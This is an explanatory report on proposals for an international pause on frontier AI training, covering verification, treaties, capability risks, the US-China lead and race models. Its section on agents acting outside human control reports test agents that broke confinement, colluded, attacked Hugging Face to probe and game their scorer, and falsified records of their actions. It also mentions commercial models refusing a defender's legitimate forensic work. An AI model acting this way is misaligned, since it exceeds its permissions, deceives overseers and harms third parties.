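# An international pause on dangerous AI development before 2030: the proposals and their feasibility

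## What is an international pause on AI development?

An international pause on AI development is a proposed agreement between states to stop training more capable general AI systems for a limited time, while existing systems stay in use. Its advocates want that time for safety research and new laws, because they fear that later systems could help people make biological weapons or escape human control. No states have signed such an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how AI restraint could be checked, sketches a pause between the United States and China in which each side declares its computing capacity, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited facilities.

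Chips and training dominate that sketch, and most others like it. The reason lies in how developers build these systems.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. An automated process sets the weights by showing the network examples and adjusting them whenever the output is wrong. In the first and largest round, called pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs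 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for a particular job. Developers then refine it in post-training. They may train it further on selected material, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. Developers then give the model tools to search the web or operate a computer, and release it.

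Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it a question. Newer "reasoning" models use more computation during inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives better results on hard problems.

AI progress comes from more computation (compute), more and better data, and better algorithms. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 performed better on a range of tests.

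A pause targets training rather than use partly because most of a model's abilities come from training, and a model that is never trained does not have to be contained. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Another reason is that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its proposed pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not affect systems already on the market. Use is far more dispersed, with OpenAI alone serving around a billion people.

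Training a model and using it are not entirely separate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference (running its models) and research and development. Since January 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A pause on pre-training alone would leave developers plenty of room to improve their existing models.

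### How to measure what a pause forbids

A rule against "more powerful" systems needs a number that two governments can both apply even if they distrust each other. The usual proposal is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. The rule would apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The campaign group PauseAI (2024), for example, would count any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It would forbid training such a model unless the developer could guarantee its safety. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, ten times that threshold.

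A compute threshold is useful because a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards. However, compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Finke (2026) states in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if the cap were below current practice, because data and algorithms would continue to improve. A pause would therefore only slow progress unless it also lowered the cap over time or restricted some research.

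Inspectors would also have to count chips, which differ in speed. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing peak speeds at a standard type of calculation. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives the example of the TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit measures computing capacity, whereas FLOP measures the total computation in a job such as a training run. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time.

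### Pause, ban, pacing and limits on use

Proposals to reduce or slow AI development are often quite different from one another, but the press tends to call all of them a "pause" or a "ban".

A pause temporarily stops the training of more capable general systems. The standard example is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. A ban has no end date and lifts only if stated conditions are met. Some politicians would go further and make a ban permanent. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on US legislation that would do this for superintelligence, which here means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built superintelligence, so such a ban could in principle leave much current work untouched, depending on where the law drew the line.

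Pacing slows the growth of capabilities while training continues. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will not use the new model during the wait for research that would make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

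A limit on particular uses of AI does not restrict training. Autonomous weapons are the clearest example. The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on them. Such a treaty would restrict how armies may use AI but would not prevent anyone from training a stronger model. A training pause, in turn, would not affect weapons that run on software already in service.

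### States sign treaties, but companies build the models

A treaty is an agreement between states, and the main rules for treaties come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the articles that Finke quotes, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty's terms allow, or at any time if all the other parties consent. A company such as OpenAI cannot be a party to such a treaty, and a treaty does not normally bind it directly, so its government has to put the treaty's obligations into domestic law and enforce them.

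This matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, which governments built themselves. The five frontier developers with the most compute in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American-owned companies or parts of companies, though Epoch AI acknowledges that its selection partly reflects its better knowledge of the US industry. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to stop one of their training runs could therefore act on the cloud provider as well as the developer.

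Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would relax the limits on AI development, whether or not the danger had passed.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to oversee. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

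Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page later listed 31,810. The institute admitted that pranksters had added people to the early list who never signed, but said that it had then tightened its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

The laboratories did not pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Even if that was true, OpenAI could have delayed GPT-5 for months without pausing in any sense the signatories cared about, because it could spend the time on research and on acquiring more chips. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew roughly 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents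 at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Musk signed the letter and went on to build one of the five companies on Epoch AI's list. His explanation, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, was that the race would happen with or without him. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt, but the reasoning is common in the industry. A company that believes its rivals will carry on gains little safety by stopping alone, and this is the main argument for moving from voluntary appeals to agreements between governments.

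The next large appeal dropped the six-month limit. On 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, the same institute launched a one-sentence statement. The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions hold:

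1. there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably;
2. there is strong public buy-in.

The signatories were unusually varied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed too, as did an adviser to the Pope and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the count above 50,000 and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015 names. This breadth is evidence that the worry crosses party lines, but weaker evidence that the signatories would accept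 the same treaty, since the statement does not say who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. It is a ban on the definitions above, because it has no end date and sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. But his remark points to a difference from 2023. The 2023 signatories wanted companies to stop something they were already doing, whereas the later ones wanted to prohibit something that does not yet exist, and nobody knows how much training would produce it.

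The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported calls on 30 November 2026 from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI to rein in advanced AI. Two days later, Senator Sanders urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

### Three tests of feasibility

A pause can be a good idea and still be impossible to carry out. Whether one is feasible before 2030 depends on three questions.

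**Can compliance be checked?** Each party needs to be able to tell whether another is training a forbidden system, with enough confidence and early enough to respond. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they warn that advances in AI could make their scheme less effective.

**Can it be enforced?** Governments have to make their own developers comply, and the parties need a way to respond to a state that cheats or doesn't join. In Finke's deliberately pessimistic scenario, no state can switch off another's AI infrastructure, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation.

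**Will the necessary states agree?** Only a few states are indispensable. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, so a pause without either country would leave out a leading developer. Each government has to believe that restraint will not give the other the lead, and that belief depends heavily on the answers to the first two questions.

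## Which AI capabilities could cause physical harm, and why act before 2030?

An AI model produces text, images and computer commands, which can injure people only if someone or something acts on them, and usually only after several further steps succeed. Advocates of a pause worry mostly about weapons made with AI help, cyberattacks on systems such as power grids and hospitals, and AI agents that act outside human control. An agent is a model that can take many actions in a row, such as running programs or searching the web, without a person approving each one. Researchers now have good evidence for the early steps on each of these routes to harm, but little or none for the last step.

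### Biological and chemical weapons

To make and use a biological weapon, a person needs the right information, materials and equipment, enough laboratory skill to produce a pathogen or toxin, and a way to release it so that people fall ill. Models help most obviously with the information. SecureBio (2026), which tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

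*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use AI models' answers at a laboratory bench, which a good score on written questions does not show. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

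Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a slight handicap or a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

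The trial's designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which are among the hardest parts of a real attempt.

The models tested are also out of date. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA fragments. Only 12 of them finished, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. On that count, the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, about double the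 original estimate. The true rate may be lower, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps more able. But the models had often given bad advice, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so how much these models would help is still a guess.

Developers have become more cautious in the meantime. Under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI rates models as High or, above that, Critical. On 30 October 2026 the company released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model that refuses fewer biology questions and is open only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI rated it High for biological and chemical risk. The model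 scored 85% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. That score counts refusals as correct answers, which OpenAI does to estimate what safety training might be hiding. OpenAI cautions that such tests cover particular skills and do not fully measure a model's ability to cause biological harm.

The most recent outside evidence does not show a sudden jump in biological capability. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was better than GPT-6 Astra on some biology tests and worse on others. More worryingly, with the outer layer of filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and versions with full safeguards refused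 every time.

The main concern may be experts rather than novices. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* quotes Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, as saying that AI amplifies existing expertise. The article also describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which researchers tried to use the company's Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One group was planning experiments to help a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone do not prove bad intent. In India, police investigated a group suspected of plotting to make the poison ricin. Its members had consulted chatbots, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

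Specialists disagree about how much protection the remaining steps offer. Experts quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* say that laboratory work still takes skill and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Automation could lower the barrier further, and OpenAI has begun to test for this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own.

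There is much less evidence about chemical weapons. OpenAI gives biological and chemical risk a single rating, but all eight tests listed under that heading in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) concern biology.

### Cyberattacks on systems that people depend on

A cyberattack hurts people when it stops something they need, such as electricity or hospital equipment, for long enough to matter. The attacker has to find a weakness, get in, move through the network without being thrown out, reach the machines that control physical equipment and then disrupt them. Human hackers have done all of this, for instance when they cut power to parts of Ukraine for several hours in December 2015. AI might change how many people could do this and how fast.

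The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress on part of this sequence with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which ends with the attacker in control of the whole network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. The second simulation matters more for physical harm because, according to The Decoder, it imitates an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery.

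These simulations are easier than real attacks. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with some access to them. AISI accepts that its results do not show how models would perform against real, defended systems. It is building harder tests that include active defences.

OpenAI's "Critical" rating is meant to cover defended systems. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions that OpenAI sets out:

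- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level of capability in a coming model. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it called its first model to reach Critical (OpenAI, 2026). It had rated all earlier models High at most. The rating is the company's own judgement of what the model could do if nothing restrained it. A commercial developer has little reason to exaggerate such a danger, though a frightening rating also advertises a powerful product. Neither the rating nor AISI's tests show a model disrupting a real power station or hospital.

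### AI agents acting outside human control

An AI agent could also do damage that nobody asked for. It would have to pursue its task by means its operators had not authorised, escape its confinement, avoid detection or shutdown for long enough, and gain control of something that can injure people. Until 2026, most of the evidence for the first two steps came from staged experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents took both steps by accident and broke into another company.

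OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

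OpenAI had unknowingly given some agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, while others refused.

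The harm was limited, and neither company reported physical injury or damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and says the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. When the company published this on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents copied some private test data into a public dataset and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

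OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. One of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July did not grasp the significance. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

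It is debatable how much can be inferred from this incident about more serious loss of control. It can be read as a security failure with ordinary remedies. OpenAI had left its best monitoring switched off for these tests, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the public product's instructions and software. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in either report suggests that they were seeking to escape human control for its own sake.

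The incident could also be seen as more worrying because a trivial goal was enough to produce a coordinated attack on a real company with real defences. METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot".

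METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and let the company redact non-public information, though they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's claims about its own response. OpenAI halted some training after the incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has cut its research systems off from the internet and now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

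There is strong evidence that AI agents can break rules, escape confinement and cooperate without permission, but no comparable evidence that they can resist a determined effort to shut them down or that they have taken over equipment that could hurt someone.

### Why advocates name the years to 2030

The later a pause begins, the more capable the systems left in use will be. Stopping training in 2027 would leave models somewhat stronger than today's, while waiting until 2030 would leave everything developers had built by then, including open-weight models. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many models from other developers, some of them open-source, would soon be as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

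Capabilities are also growing quickly. One common measure is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. AISI calculates from METR's data that, for software tasks at an 80% success rate, this time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, models could complete tasks about 380 times as long after three more years. This calculation shows why advocates are in a hurry, but it is a weak forecast. AISI warns that its similar curve for cyber tasks is neither a prediction nor a law, and AISI's longest tasks are already too easy for the best models, so recent progress is hard to measure.

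The greater worry is recursive self-improvement, which could leave a government months rather than years to notice a dangerous capability and respond. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. The group has since revised its dates more than once. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, close to AISI's figure.

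OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it claimed to have reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to work on. The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has reasons to set an ambitious one because it needs investors, but the target does at least show what the company is spending its money on.

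Other forecasters expect far slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The experts' median date was 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

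These dates are less contradictory than they look. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI research is only one occupation, and its results are often easy for a computer to check. AI could therefore automate much of it by 2028 and still fall short of that definition for decades, unless the automated research removed the remaining gaps. The two camps disagree about whether it would. Dangerous capabilities could arrive before either date. In 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, without claiming that it could replace every lawyer and accountant.

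### Slow adoption and better defences

Sceptics doubt that rapid progress in AI will quickly lead to harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies take decades to spread through an economy, because organisations have to change how they work, and that they spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The novice trial gives this view some support, since models that did very well on biology tests in 2025 made little measurable difference to novices' laboratory work. If the sceptics are right, governments have more time than the pace of AI progress suggests, and could use it to protect targets rather than stop research.

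Defenders also benefit from AI. Hugging Face used it to detect the July intrusion and to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. Commercial models refused to help with the reconstruction because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead. A ban on open-weight models would have removed that option.

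Governments are also strengthening defences against biological attack. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker from obtaining materials even if a chatbot gave them good advice.

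However, the argument from slow adoption applies only to organisations such as companies and public bodies, which have to train staff, satisfy regulators and replace old equipment. A criminal group has to do none of this, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days. Slow adoption would delay many of the economic effects of AI, but it would also delay some of the defences, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI are often slow to fix their security. A hospital that takes five years to introduce a new system may take just as long to replace a vulnerable one.

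## Why would countries need to stop together, and what would it cost them?

Slow adoption and better defences may give governments some extra time. Advocates of a pause think they need more, and that the leading countries can only get it by stopping together. They argue that:

1. AI developed in one country could cause a disaster in others;
2. research on making AI safe is behind research on making it more capable;
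3. extra time would help safety researchers and governments to catch up;
4. no country or company will stop for long unless its rivals stop too.

Dangerous AI developed in one country could harm others, so a country could not protect itself just by limiting its own development. Countries are also unwilling to stop alone, so they would need a treaty to stop together.

### How well does the argument hold up?

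Only some harms would cross borders. A contagious pathogen would spread, and an AI system that nobody could shut down would threaten every country. A cyberattack on one city's power supply would mostly be a national problem, although the attacker might be abroad or using a foreign open-weight model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that losing control of superintelligence would hurt both the country that built it and its rival. That is plausible for the worst outcomes but exaggerates how widely many smaller harms would be shared.

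Safety research does seem to be behind. Its central problem is alignment, getting an AI system to act as its designers intend. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved even the easier versions of this problem. Users can still trick models into answering forbidden requests, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a more recent example. But there is no agreed way to measure safety progress, so nobody can say whether the gap is growing. Experts also disagree about how much is at stake. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which most AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, below 10% if AI came to outperform people at every task, but 38% put it at 10% or higher.

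Extra time would probably help, though perhaps less and less as a pause went on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine a race that doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of frontier models, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one arrived. Legislatures and treaty negotiators could not double their speed too.

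The usual objection to a pause is that safety researchers need stronger models. Methods that work on today's systems may fail on later ones, and AI may eventually do much of the safety research, so a pause could slow safety work too. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI able to solve alignment might be too dangerous to build, while a weaker one might not solve it. Neither side has much evidence. But during a pause researchers would still have the existing models, which they are far from understanding, and governments could use the time to write laws. Scher and colleagues want the option to continue the halt for decades, because they think five years might not be enough.

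Companies sometimes stop alone, but only briefly. OpenAI halted some training after the July attack, and Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait. Companies are much less willing to accept a long pause that rivals could ignore. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve.

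### How much time would the United States gain by stopping alone?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Most estimates put the US lead over China at close to six months. Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in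 the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026.

Reports of near parity between the US and China rely on measures that are hard to convert into a lead in months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' best models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said this may mean the lead has collapsed. But Anthropic had already introduced a new flagship model in June, and popularity with users is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. The Council on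 Foreign Relations thinks the gap may even be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up their research. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models.

Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a Chinese company would need to catch up to where the Americans stopped. It might then progress more slowly, because it would have no leader to copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a follower can train its models on a leader's outputs, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead. So a US-only pause could delay the most dangerous systems by more than six months, but the United States would lose its lead.

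### A game between two countries

A simple example shows why two countries might both race even if both would prefer to stop. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Each of two countries either pauses or races. If both pause, neither gains or loses anything. A country that races alone gains 20 and its rival loses 20. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country would lose 1,000, so every percentage point of risk adds an average loss of 10 for each country.

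| | Chance of catastrophe if one races | Chance if both race | Each, if both pause | Country racing alone | Its paused rival | Each, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 1% | 2% | 0 | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| Higher risk | 3% | 4% | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 |

At the lower risk, a country whose rival pauses gets 10 by racing and 0 by pausing. If its rival races, it loses 20 by racing and 30 by pausing. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each loses 20, although both would have got 0 if they had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a country certain that its rival would pause would do better by cheating.

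A penalty could remove the incentive to cheat. Cheating gains a country 10 whatever its rival does. If the penalty for detected cheating is 40, the expected penalty exceeds that gain once the chance of detection is above 25%. With a penalty of 100, a chance above 10% would be enough.

At the higher risk, a country loses 10 by racing against a paused rival, so it should pause if it expects restraint. But if its rival races, it loses 40 by racing and 50 by pausing. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable, because neither country can do better by changing course alone. The countries need assurance that the other will pause, rather than penalties for racing. With these numbers, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections would be useful at both levels of risk, to catch cheats at the lower level and to reassure honest governments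 at the higher one.

Each country's choice depends on how much risk its own racing adds. Racing improves its position by 20 whatever its rival does, so a country gains on balance from racing if doing so adds less than two percentage points of risk. In the higher-risk case, the first country to race adds three points, but the second adds only one. If the second also added more than two, both countries would pause out of self-interest, without an agreement.

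### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

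A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is small, teams differ little in capability, so cutting corners on safety matters more.

A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Suppose *μ* is 1 and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so enmity, *e*, is also 1. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution, while five still have a 60% chance of disaster.

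Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. In a model of two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if they can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. The teams in this model choose only how careful to be and cannot agree to stop, so the result doesn't directly apply to the inspections that a pause would need.

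*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is intermediate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. So it may be helpful to know whether a rival has slowed down, even though it may be dangerous to know how strong it is.

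In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, although detection that is fast enough removes this problem. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. These models describe companies that maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think they may also apply to the United States and China.

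Roussel and colleagues model states directly, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that two countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level and each fears coming second more than catastrophe. If China is catching up, a pause may therefore be getting harder to agree on. Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think governments will become more afraid of losing control of AI as evidence accumulates. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

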